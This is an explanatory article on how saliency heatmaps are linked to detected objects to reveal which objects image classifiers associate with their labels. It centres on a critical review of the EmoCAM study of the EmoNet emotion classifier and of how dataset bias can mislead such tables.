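# Linking Saliency Heatmaps to Detected Objects: What Image Classifiers Associate with Their Labels, and How Dataset Bias Misleads Them

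## Heatmaps, object detectors and what it means to rely on an object

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "kitchen" or "zebra". A saliency heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, gives each region of the photograph a score for how much it contributed to the label. Displayed as colours over the photograph, the scores show where the classifier's evidence seems to lie, but not what is there. A person can easily name what is highlighted in one heatmap, but nobody can do this consistently for fifty thousand.

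Researchers therefore combine heatmaps with a second model that locates and names objects. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object of a known category, and a segmentation model outlines objects or regions pixel by pixel. An object counts as highlighted if its box or outline scores high on the heatmap. Counting highlighted objects across a dataset gives a table of associations, which are regular pairings of an object category with a label. *EmoCAM* (Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens, 2024) builds such a table for an emotion classifier. It finds food paired with craving, which seems sensible, but also plants paired with surprise, which seems odd.

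These tables are mainly useful for catching dataset bias, where a skewed collection of pictures has taught a classifier to rely on the wrong thing. But an odd entry can also come from the pictures used to examine the classifier, from the detector, or from the heatmap. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how each part works.

### From a score to a heatmap

A classifier computes a score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2.0 for "kitchen", 1.0 for "dining room" and 0.1 for "bathroom" become 66%, 24% and 10%. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM, the two heatmap methods that matter most here, explain the score rather than the probability, since a label's probability can rise just because other labels' scores fall.

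Both methods were made for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the previous layer's output. Every filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. By the last of these layers, the patterns can be as complex as an animal's head, and the grid still preserves their rough positions.

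Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used that fact to build the class activation map. Their networks add up the cells of each feature map to get one number per map, multiply each number by a learned weight for the label, and add the results to get the label's score. Since this is all multiplication and addition, the order can change: weight the maps first, and sum over positions afterwards. The halfway result is the heatmap:

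$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that map for label $c$. The cells of $M_c$ add up to the label's score, so each cell's value is its share of that total. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The bright region fell on the toothbrush for the label "brushing teeth" and on the chainsaw for "cutting trees". The map also changes with the label when the photograph stays the same. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

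The catch is that the method needs a network whose pooled feature maps lead straight to the scores. Zhou and colleagues had to strip layers from popular networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost one or two points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a cell is the amount by which the score would change per small increase in that cell's value. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each feature map, uses the averages as weights, sums the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values:

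$$g_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)},\qquad H_c(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k g_k^c\, f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $s_c$ is the score for label $c$ before softmax, $f_k(x,y)$ is again the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, $N$ is the number of cells in the map, $g_k^c$ is the map's weight, and $H_c$ is the heatmap. Taking the larger of 0 and the sum replaces negative numbers with zero. On a network of the type Zhou and colleagues built, Grad-CAM reduces to their class activation map.

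As a toy example, suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Map 1 responds to hobs and map 2 to cushions, though real feature maps seldom have such clear meanings. The gradients of the "kitchen" score over map 1 are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which average to 0.5, so a stronger response to hobs raises the score. The gradients over map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, which average to −0.25, so a stronger response to cushions lowers it.

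| Cell | Map 1 (hob) | Map 2 (cushion) | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the cushions on the left count against "kitchen" and the right is empty, yet both come out as zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to other categories and because the maps otherwise tend to spill beyond the object. A table built on Grad-CAM therefore leaves out evidence against a label. It is also limited by the resolution of the maps. On the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the grid has about 14 by 14 cells, so a wristwatch and the hand next to it can easily share one.

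Later variants keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) describes several, including Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients. Score-CAM masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and sets that map's weight by how the label's score changes.

Two other families of heatmap used in the cases work at the level of single pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the classifier's output and pass it backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron holds 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel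 values add up to the output. Pixels can also have negative values, which mark them as evidence against the label. Grad-CAM discards this evidence.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, answer a problem with plain gradients. Once a score has levelled off, its gradient is zero, even for a pixel that did much to raise it. The method therefore starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real photograph, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

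$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the baseline and $F$ the classifier's output. The values for all pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the highlighted pixels lay on the leaf. That may be context the network really used. They also warn that it is hard to separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving heatmap method, a difficulty that returns with the watermarks and mammograms.

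### Boxes, outlines and lists of names

An object detector returns, for each object it finds, the corners of a rectangle, a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. The user picks a confidence cut-off, below which detections are discarded. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, runs a standard detector on a photograph of two cats and two remote controls. With a cut-off of 0.7, it returns only those four objects. A lower cut-off adds overlapping guesses such as "couch" and "bed", both with a confidence of around 0.54. Because these two boxes cover most of the image, a table of associations would credit them with whatever the heatmap highlighted.

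A box also includes some of the object's surroundings. The box around a bicycle contains a good deal of road, so heat on that road counts as heat on the bicycle. Outlines avoid most of this, but they require a model that labels every pixel.

Most detectors are also limited to the categories in their training dataset. PASCAL VOC has 20 categories, COCO has 80 and Open Images has 601. Doulfoukar and colleagues chose Open Images because they found the other two too restrictive. An object without a category is either missing from the table or listed under another name. In one of Birchfield's street photographs, a segmentation model with the 20 VOC categories labels the upper half of a tram "train" and the lower half "bus", because VOC has no "tram" category.

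Open-vocabulary models remove this limit by searching for whatever the user types. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every instance of it in an image. The model estimates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in the image and multiplies it by a score for each candidate region. Its main training set covers 4 million distinct phrases, and its benchmark covers 207,000. The current version, Meta's *SAM 3.1*, adds a shared memory for handling several objects together.

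Free wording can be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues point out that "mouse" can mean the animal or the device, and that annotators may disagree on whether a mirror includes its frame. A curated list settles much of this in advance with definitions. Synonyms also cause problems. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) gave four open-vocabulary detectors several equivalent names for the same object and compared the best name with the worst. The gap in accuracy ranged from about 5 points out of 100 for the steadiest detector to almost 30 for the least steady. In one photograph of a food truck, a detector drew the same box for "person" and "human", but its confidence was 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human", so a cut-off of 0.10 would let only "person" into the table. The choice of words is therefore part of the measurement, and a second run with synonyms is a simple check.

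### The general recipe

Given a heatmap and the detected objects, the procedure is short. Doulfoukar and colleagues describe it for bounding boxes, and it works much the same way with outlines.

1. Run the classifier on an image, note the label it gives, and compute the heatmap for that label.
2. Run the detector or segmentation model on the same image to get named regions.
3. Score each region by its average heat, that is, the sum of the heatmap values inside it divided by its area, and keep the regions above a threshold.
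4. Repeat for every image, and count for each pair of object and label the number of images in which at least one such object passed the threshold. Divide by the number of images with that label to get a percentage.

The table lists the label the classifier predicted, whether or not it was correct. Doulfoukar and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, which they chose by eye on a limited set of images.

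Averaging over area favours small regions. Rescaling the toy heatmap so that its highest cell is 1 gives cells of 1, 0.375, 0 and 0. A box around the top left cell alone, say a knob on the hob, scores 1. A box around the whole top row, the hob, scores only 0.69, although it contains all of the heat. A box around the entire image still scores 0.34 and passes the threshold. Doulfoukar and colleagues name the size problem as a limitation and suggest using a score that accounts for size, or outlines instead of boxes.

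Percentages can also mislead because common objects are often highlighted whatever the label. Suppose a classifier labels 200 of 1,000 photographs of rooms "kitchen", and the highlighted objects include a person in 120 of those 200 (60%) and an oven in 90 (45%). Across all 1,000 photographs, the percentages, called base rates, are 58% for people and 10% for ovens. Dividing an object's percentage for one label by its base rate gives its lift, which is 1.03 for people and 4.5 for ovens. The "kitchen" label is therefore strongly associated with ovens and hardly at all with people, even though people are highlighted in more of the kitchens.

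### What an association can mean

A high lift shows that an object and a label are associated in a particular set of heatmaps. Whether that association is desirable depends on three questions that writers often conflate: does the pairing look sensible to a person, does it hold outside this dataset, and does the classifier's output depend on the object?

Suppose an estate agent has trained the room classifier on the firm's own photographs and examines it using pictures sent by clients. Four objects stand out for the label "kitchen".

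| Highlighted object | Looks sensible? | Holds in other photographs? | Output depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit bowl | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oven | Yes | Yes | No |
| Row of waist-high sockets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cat | No | No | No |

The firm's stylist put a fruit bowl in every kitchen before the photographer came, and the classifier learned to associate the bowl with kitchens. Painting out the bowl switches the label to "dining room". Painting out the oven changes little, because cupboards and worktops provide the same evidence. Sockets are an unexpected but valid cue, since kitchens generally have a row of them above the worktop. The cat belongs to a client who sent in many pictures. It sleeps on the worktop, so its box includes some of the heat that is due to the worktop.

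The fruit bowl is a case of training-data bias, because a skew in the training images has made the classifier rely on the wrong object. The cat is a case of evaluation-data bias, because a skew in the images used for the examination produces an association that the classifier does not use. A reader using only common sense would worry about the cat and accept the fruit bowl, although the fruit bowl is the one entry that will cause failures in other people's kitchens.

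An association is plausible if a person finds it sensible for the task. Calling it plausible is a judgement about meaning and involves no test of the model. "Spurious" is harder to define. In statistics it describes a correlation that is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers use it that way. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is one a human would not use, or does harm. All four objections apply to one of Bell and Wang's examples, a pneumonia detector that picked up the metal token radiology technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray.

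A correlation can be non-causal without being spurious. Here, a spurious association is one that holds in a particular dataset but not in general, so a classifier that uses it fails elsewhere. The fruit bowl is an example. Tides and bright nights are correlated because the moon drives both, but this correlation is not spurious, because it is stable and would predict tides quite well.

Reliance is a property of the classifier, so studying the data alone cannot establish it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers whose reasoning carries over to images, defines an attribute $a$ as correlated with a label $y$ in the training data when $P(y\mid a)\neq P(y)$, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. A trained model may use only some of the correlated attributes. The inequality holds for both a cow's horns and the grass under its feet, so someone still has to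 decide which correlations are unwanted.

Reliance can be tested with a counterfactual image, which is a copy of a picture with one thing altered, such as an object removed or pasted in. If the classifier's output changes, it relies on that object. Birchfield's lecture notes have a small demonstration with 300 training pictures each of cats and cars. Every car picture had a white square in the corner, and the network learned to use it. Its accuracy was 98% on test images with the marker and 63% on those without it, while a network trained without the marker scored 83.5% and 86.5% respectively. For the first network, Grad-CAM's hottest point landed on the marker in every marked image, but it also landed on that corner in 92% of the images that had no marker. Overlaying a detector's output on the heatmap would have attributed the prediction to whatever object was in that corner.

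The most direct evidence that the three answers can differ comes from Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and added a shortcut that correlated with the correct label: a coloured square in the corner, a certain type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then tried several training methods meant to make a classifier use the garment. They measured plausibility by how much of the heatmap fell on the garment, and generalization by accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer correlated with the label. To measure reliance, they compared accuracy on images showing only the garment with accuracy on images showing only the shortcut.

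Methods that worked on the heatmap itself, for instance by penalizing heat outside the garment, increased the share of heat on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A heatmap can therefore look right even though the classifier's behaviour has barely changed. Training on copies of the images that showed only the garment improved behaviour more, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and making the classifier depend more on the garment. It helped much less against the tint, which also colours the garment and so remains after masking.

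## An emotion classifier and the objects it highlights

EmoCAM closely follows the general method, and everything needed to repeat it is public except the images used to train its classifier, EmoNet, which assigns an emotion to a whole photograph. Because those images are private, Doulfoukar and colleagues began the project to find out whether EmoNet relies on meaningful cues or on spurious correlations in its training data.

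### The classifier and the photographs

Philip Kragel and three colleagues published EmoNet in 2019. They replaced the last layer of AlexNet, an early network for naming objects, and trained the new layer on 137,482 pictures labeled with the emotion each evokes in viewers. The layer before it has 4,096 units, according to *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, a brain-imaging study that uses EmoNet. Each emotion score is therefore a weighted sum of 4,096 values that AlexNet had learned to compute for telling objects apart. A classifier trained this way is likely to associate emotions with objects, even where a person would judge by posture or expression.

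Doulfoukar and colleagues report that EmoNet has 26 labels. *FindingEmo* (Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same group, puts the number at 20, as does the brain-imaging study. Twenty is probably right, since 26 is the number of categories in EMOTIC, a different emotion dataset. The labels include craving, sexual desire, horror, awe and surprise. EmoNet could sort pictures accurately and consistently for only 11 of the 20, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeing is feeling*. Some columns of the EmoCAM table may therefore group photographs that have little in common.

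The photographs come from FindingEmo, a dataset of 25,869 public images from the web. Each shows several people in an everyday social setting, and annotators chose one of 24 emotions for the scene as a whole. Mertens and colleagues explain why they label the whole scene with a picture of a bride in tears. Her face alone suggests distress, but the wedding gown makes happy tears more likely, and the groom reading from a sheet of paper confirms them. Objects can be good evidence of emotion, so gowns or cakes in a table of highlighted objects need not indicate a problem.

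The two datasets define emotion differently. EmoNet learned to predict the emotion a picture evokes in the viewer. *AICA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, classes FindingEmo as a dataset of expressed emotion, meaning what the people in the picture seem to feel. A photograph of a family dinner may evoke craving in a hungry viewer while the diners themselves look content. This mismatch doesn't affect the EmoCAM table, which uses only EmoNet's own predictions, but it prevents anyone from using FindingEmo's labels to make separate tables for correct and incorrect predictions.

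Doulfoukar and colleagues ran a Python version of EmoNet that Mertens had converted from the original Matlab code. The package, available from PyPI's *EmoNet* page, includes two test images for checking that its outputs closely match the original's.

### Scoring the boxes

YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, supplies the boxes, using the 601 categories of Open Images. Doulfoukar and colleagues keep every box with an "IoU score" above 0.005. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It measures how well a detector's box fits a correct one, so it can't be computed for a new photograph, which has no correct boxes to compare with. Mertens and colleagues use the same detector weights and describe 0.005 as a probability cut-off, so the score is presumably the detector's confidence.

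In that case, the cut-off is extremely low. The "couch" and "bed" detections in Birchfield's photograph of two cats had a confidence of about 0.54, a hundred times the EmoCAM threshold. Nearly all detections, even very uncertain ones, go on to the next step, so the filtering depends on the heatmap.

For the main results, Doulfoukar and colleagues compute the heatmap with Grad-CAM on EmoNet's last convolutional layer, which gave better results than the other layers and combinations of layers they tried. They then score each box by its average heat, as in the recipe, and treat the boxes scoring above 0.3 as the objects that contributed most to the prediction.

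Doulfoukar and colleagues use a portrait to illustrate the resulting bias towards small boxes. The box around the subject's ear has the highest average in the picture, although the ear is clearly not what matters most. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| Box | Area in pixels | Total heat | Average heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 120 × 150 = 18,000 | 8,100 | 0.45 |
| Ear | 20 × 30 = 600 | 480 | 0.80 |

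The face has 17 times as much total heat as the ear, but its cool forehead and chin lower its average. The ear lies on a hot spot, but the heatmap is too coarse to show whether the ear caused it. The heatmap's grid is about 14 by 14 cells, so each cell spans about 7% of the photograph's width. The ear spans only 3%, so it takes its value from a cell it shares with cheek and hair.

This causes a problem when the large box falls just short of the threshold. In the example, both boxes pass, so the table records one face and one ear, and the ear's higher score has no further effect. But if the face held 5,000 units of heat instead of 8,100, its average would be 0.28, and the table would record an ear and no face.

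Scoring by total heat would favor large boxes instead, and a box around the entire photograph would always score highest. Replacing boxes with outlines would solve only part of the problem. An oval face fills about 79% of its box, so if all 8,100 units of heat lay inside the outline, the average would rise from 0.45 to 0.57, still well below the ear's 0.80. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) builds its tables from named segments, and the photo geolocation case uses a score that corrects for size.

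### Two versions of the table

The counts from the last step of the recipe form an association matrix, with a row for each object category and a column for each emotion. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the number of images with label $j$ that have a highlighted object of category $i$. Dividing it by $n_j$, the total number of images with label $j$, gives the percentage.

Dividing each count by the number of photographs with that label can reverse the order of the entries. Suppose EmoNet labels 6,000 photographs "Joy" and 400 "Excitement", and sports equipment is highlighted in 300 of the "Joy" photographs and 100 of the "Excitement" ones. Sports equipment is then linked more with joy by raw count, but more with excitement by percentage, 25% to 5%.

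A percentage also doesn't show how many images it is based on. If plants are highlighted in 20% of the 3,000 photographs with some label, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. With only 60 photographs, it is about 10 points, and an odd entry may be due to chance in a few pictures. FindingEmo's annotators chose surprise, or a milder or stronger form of it, for only 888 images, compared with 7,026 for joy, though EmoNet's predictions may be distributed differently.

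The paper defines the matrix entries in two slightly different ways. In the text, an entry counts the images in which an object category "has been detected at least once". The figure caption also requires the detection to be important enough, with a box score above 0.3. Doulfoukar and colleagues almost certainly used the caption's definition, because the text introduces the matrix as an analysis of the boxes that passed the threshold.

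Read literally, the text describes a table that uses no heatmaps and just counts the objects that appear in photographs with each label. That table would be a good baseline. If food appears in 40% of the "Craving" photographs and is highlighted in 38% of them, the heatmaps add very little, and the association mostly reflects which pictures EmoNet labels "Craving". If food appears equally often under every label but is highlighted mainly under "Craving", the heatmaps show an association that a simple count would miss.

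### Faces, clothing and some odd pairs

Doulfoukar and colleagues show the 25 categories with the highest average percentage across all labels. Human features dominate, with "Clothing" first and "Human face" second for every emotion. Among the more specific associations, sports equipment with excitement and food with craving seemed logical to them. Furniture with interest and plants with surprise made less sense, and they suspected bias in EmoNet's training data, in FindingEmo, or in both.

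They call the focus on faces encouraging because it fits what psychologists know about how people recognize emotion. But the table is only weak evidence that EmoNet favours faces, since every FindingEmo photograph shows several people and there is nearly always a face to highlight. Suppose the detector finds faces in 95% of photographs and the heatmap highlights them in 60% of those, while the detector finds hats in 8% and the heatmap highlights them in 75% of those. The table would show 57% for faces and 6% for hats, even though the heatmap is more likely to highlight a hat than a face when each is present. Testing whether EmoNet favours faces would require comparing how often the heatmap highlights each kind of object when it is present.

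The detector's vocabulary is also skewed towards people. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, report that the categories that most often appear together are people and their parts, such as a woman and a human face, arm, hair or nose. Their boxes overlap, so a single hot spot on a woman's head can add to the rows for woman, face, hair and nose. Human features would therefore fill many of the 25 rows even if the heatmaps highlighted people no more often than other things.

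The opposite happens to categories that Open Images divides into finer ones. Its annotators gave each object only the most specific label available, so a man has a box for "man" and none for "person". A detector that has learned to do the same will tend to label a tennis ball only as "tennis ball", which adds nothing to "Sports equipment". The rows for broad categories may therefore understate their associations.

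Clothing ranks first and faces second, but the clothing result is harder to interpret. A box around a jacket contains the wearer's torso and often the arms, so heat caused by a raised fist or a slumped posture counts as clothing. EmoNet may also be responding to the clothes themselves, such as a team shirt or a wedding dress. The table cannot show which explanation is correct, and the conclusion that EmoNet attends to people in a human-like way depends on the answer.

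For every photograph in FindingEmo, annotators marked what had led them to their choice, with options such as facial expression, body language and staging. Researchers could check whether the heatmaps are stronger on faces in photographs where the annotators relied on facial expression. This comparison with human judgment would be imperfect, because the annotators were judging expressed emotion, but it would be more direct than a general appeal to psychology.

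Choosing rows by their average also hides some of the most interesting entries. An object highlighted in 60% of the photographs for one emotion and in none for the other 19 has a very high lift for that emotion, but it averages only 3%. The table would leave it out in favor of an object highlighted in 5% of the photographs for every emotion. For finding biases, choosing the rows with the highest lift would work better, provided each is based on enough images.

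The odd pairs deserve a closer look because they seem implausible, but their implausibility doesn't establish that they fail on other photographs or that EmoNet uses furniture or plants at all.

### Five heatmap methods and why they agree

To test whether the results depend on Grad-CAM, Doulfoukar and colleagues rebuilt the matrix with four other methods. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the label's score drops when that map is switched off. LIFT-CAM weights each map by its estimated share of the score. LIME hides random combinations of image regions and fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the regions left visible. The fourth method was Bach and colleagues' layer-wise relevance propagation.

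For each method, Doulfoukar and colleagues combined the raw counts for all Open Images categories into one list. They compared the lists in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have their entries in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were consistently high and all statistically significant. They concluded that the choice of method should make little difference.

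Much of this agreement is guaranteed. Each count is a product of three numbers:

$$a_{ij}=n_j\times d_{ij}\times h_{ij}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of images with label $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the share of those images in which the detector finds category $i$, and $h_{ij}$ is the share of *those* in which the heatmap highlights it. The labels come from EmoNet and the detections from YOLOv3, so $n_j$ and $d_{ij}$ are identical for all five methods and only $h_{ij}$ can differ. $n_j$ and $d_{ij}$ also vary far more than $h_{ij}$, since some labels and objects are hundreds of times as common as others.

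Suppose there are 4,000 photographs labelled "Joy" and 200 labelled "Craving". Method A highlights 80% of the faces and 40% of the food, while method B highlights 40% of the faces and 80% of the food. Both highlight 40% of the plants.

| Object and label | Images where detected | Count, method A | Count, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, Joy | 3,600 | 2,880 | 1,440 |
| Food, Joy | 800 | 320 | 640 |
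| Plant, Joy | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Face, Craving | 180 | 144 | 72 |
| Food, Craving | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Plant, Craving | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The two methods give different estimates of how much each object matters to the classifier. For "Craving", method A puts faces far ahead of food, at 72% against 20%, while method B puts food slightly ahead, at 40% against 36%. The rank correlation is still 0.94, because only two neighbouring entries change places.

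The effect is probably stronger in the real matrix, because any of the 601 categories that the detector never finds adds a row of zeros to every method's list, and these rows match perfectly. Testing for statistical significance doesn't help either, because each list has 12,020 entries (601 categories times 20 labels). If the entries were independent, a correlation of just 0.02 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

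A fairer test would compare only the $h_{ij}$ values, and only for pairs with enough detections to make those values reliable. Another option is to build a matrix from deliberately wrong heatmaps, for example by giving each photograph another photograph's heatmap. If that matrix correlated at 0.9 with the Grad-CAM matrix, a correlation of 0.95 between two real methods would be unimpressive.

LIFT-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation both produced a notable association between pillows and sexual desire, which Doulfoukar and colleagues did not observe with the other methods. They describe the remaining differences between methods as differences in strength. Someone checking the table for suspicious entries would therefore miss the pillow association with some methods, and a high correlation between methods over thousands of entries would not reveal this.

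Even if the agreement is real, the heatmaps may not be specific to the label. Zhou and colleagues obtained different maps for "dome" and "palace" in the photograph of a domed building, but such differences may not be typical. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed heatmaps for a classifier's top two labels on the same image and measured how much the hottest 5% of pixels overlapped. They tested five methods from the class activation family, including Grad-CAM, on four convolutional networks and two datasets. For most of the methods, the typical overlap was not clearly below half, even for labels with little in common.

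Williamson and colleagues did not test EmoNet, but the same problem seems likely with emotions, since "Joy" and "Excitement" have more in common than many pairs of objects. If a photograph gets much the same heatmap for both labels, the table's columns differ mainly because they contain different photographs, and the table would be close to the baseline without heatmaps. One could check this by recomputing every heatmap for EmoNet's second-choice emotion while still filing the photograph under its first choice. If food stayed just as strongly associated with craving, the heatmaps would be adding little that is specific to craving.

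Williamson and colleagues also offer a remedy. Their method finds the labels that the classifier most often confuses with the target, averages the gradients of those labels' scores, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. The remainder reflects evidence for the target over the labels it is confused with. The resulting maps overlapped less between labels than those of the other five methods.

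### Pasting in a rugby ball

The most informative part of EmoCAM tests an edited photograph instead of using heatmaps. Doulfoukar and colleagues took a photograph of two people that EmoNet labelled "Joy" with a probability of 92.9%, and pasted a rugby ball first over one person's head and then elsewhere. With the ball over the head, "Joy" fell to 30.2% and "Excitement" rose from 1.8% to 66.1%.

The probabilities come from a softmax, so the natural logarithm of their ratio is the difference between the two underlying scores. The last column shows this difference, which makes the positions easier to compare.

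| Position of the ball | Joy | Excitement | Excitement score minus Joy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ball | 92.9% | 1.8% | −3.9 |
| Over the first person's head | 30.2% | 66.1% | 0.8 |
| Immediately left of that face | 34.2% | 62.1% | 0.6 |
| Immediately right of that face | 43.9% | 42.1% | 0.0 |
| Over the second person's head | 52.0% | 30.7% | −0.5 |

Doulfoukar and colleagues stress how much the ball's position matters, but the percentages support this more than the scores do. The ball raises the score for "Excitement" relative to "Joy" by 4.7 in the most effective position and by 3.4 in the least effective one, so most of the change happens wherever the ball is placed. The position determines whether the change is large enough to alter the top label, which happens in only two of the four positions. Covering the face also seems to explain little of the effect, because the ball has nearly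 as much effect immediately to the left of the face.

EmoNet does rely on the ball, at least in this photograph. The table had suggested this by associating sports equipment with excitement, which helped Doulfoukar and colleagues choose an object that would fool the classifier. A person checking the table for problems would have passed over this entry, because the association is plausible. But EmoNet applies it much too crudely, even to a ball in mid-air next to someone's ear when no match is in progress. A classifier with this habit could well label a memorial service "Excitement" if there were a rugby ball on the coffin.

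EmoNet's labels describe what a viewer feels, and a viewer might reasonably feel something different about a person with a rugby ball for a head, so the change in scores may not be an error. Doulfoukar and colleagues did not ask anyone how the altered pictures made them feel. The picture with the ball beside the face is stronger evidence against EmoNet, because the scene changes less but the scores change almost as much.

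The result from one photograph could be a fluke, so they repeated the test on the whole dataset with a rugby ball, a soccer ball and a lotus flower. They scaled each object to a fifth of the photograph's height and pasted it at 17 fixed positions, one at a time. This produced 51 altered copies of each of the 25,869 photographs, or about 1.3 million images. A soccer ball of this size covers only about 2.4% of a photograph in the common 4:3 format. For each object and position, they recorded how many photographs changed label and which new label was most frequent.

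Both balls changed far more labels than the lotus. For the rugby ball, the share of photographs whose label changed differed by more than 10 percentage points between some positions, with no clear pattern. Doulfoukar and colleagues suggest that what the ball covers matters more than where it is. "Excitement" was the most frequent new label at 7 of the 17 positions for the soccer ball, at 4 for the rugby ball and at none for the lotus.

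The kind of object therefore matters, but "Excitement" is not the usual result. At 13 of the 17 positions, the rugby ball most often changed the label to "Admiration" or "Joy", so the first photograph was a favourable case. The number of switches to "Excitement" also depends on the original labels, since a photograph that EmoNet already labels "Excitement" cannot switch to it.

The lotus is a useful but imperfect control. It is as tall as the balls but differs in shape and colour. The 1,000 ImageNet categories on which networks like AlexNet usually train also include "rugby ball" and "soccer ball" but no lotus, so EmoNet may respond strongly to the balls partly because its older layers learned to recognize them. Better controls would include a plain grey disc, which covers the same area as a soccer ball without depicting anything, and a familiar object unrelated to sport. Doulfoukar and colleagues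 propose pasting objects onto heads and other detected features, then running EmoCAM on the altered photographs to see whether the heat moves when the label changes.

The lotus also provides a rough test, which they do not discuss, of the odd pairing between plants and surprise. If plants pushed EmoNet towards "Surprise", a pasted flower should do so too, at least in some positions. The most frequent new label was always "Admiration", "Excitement" or "Joy", and never "Surprise". This is weak evidence, because a single cut-out flower may not affect EmoNet as a hedge or a pot plant would, and a rare label can gain many photographs without becoming the most frequent new label. Still, it suggests that EmoNet may not use plants as a cue for surprise, and that the two may be paired in the table for some other reason.

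## How biased data could produce the odd emotion associations

The lotus test did not rule out that plants appear in the "Surprise" column without EmoNet using them as a cue. Doulfoukar and colleagues suspected a bias in the images that trained EmoNet, in the FindingEmo photographs, or in both. The measurement could also contribute, because the highlighted area around a face can extend onto nearby objects, and the detector can report plants and chairs that aren't there.

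### Training frames from about two thousand videos

EmoNet's 137,482 training pictures are less varied than the same number of unrelated pictures would be, because many are frames from the same videos. According to The Next Web's *This AI detects 11 types of emotions from a selfie* (2019), the researchers took the frames from 2,187 videos sorted into 27 emotion categories and excluded any emotion with fewer than 1,000 frames. That exclusion probably reduced the 27 categories to EmoNet's 20 labels.

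This is about 63 frames per video, and frames from one video tend to show the same room, people and furniture. An emotion could therefore reach 1,000 frames with only 16 videos of average length. If two of those videos were filmed in a garden, one in eight training pictures for that emotion would show plants. In a set of 1,000 unrelated photographs, 125 would have to show gardens to produce the same skew. "Surprise" may well have had more than 16 videos, since an even split would give each of the 27 categories about 81, but even 81 is a small sample of the places where people film.

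EmoNet can easily learn such a skew because it computes its emotion scores from features that AlexNet learned for classifying objects. *Learning Visual Emotion Representations From Web Data* (2020) argues that this kind of pretraining is unsuitable for emotion because it mainly teaches a network to distinguish object categories, and the same object can evoke different emotions in different contexts.

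Other results suggest that object features are more useful than that. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes units that respond selectively to emotional content in every layer of VGG-16, which was trained only to recognize objects. The same network with random weights had no such units. Mertens and colleagues found that networks pretrained on objects predicted FindingEmo's emotion labels slightly better than networks pretrained on places. Both views can be true, because a network uses whatever features help it predict the label. Object features help because they carry real information about emotion, but a plant will also help if plants and surprise happen to coincide in the training frames.

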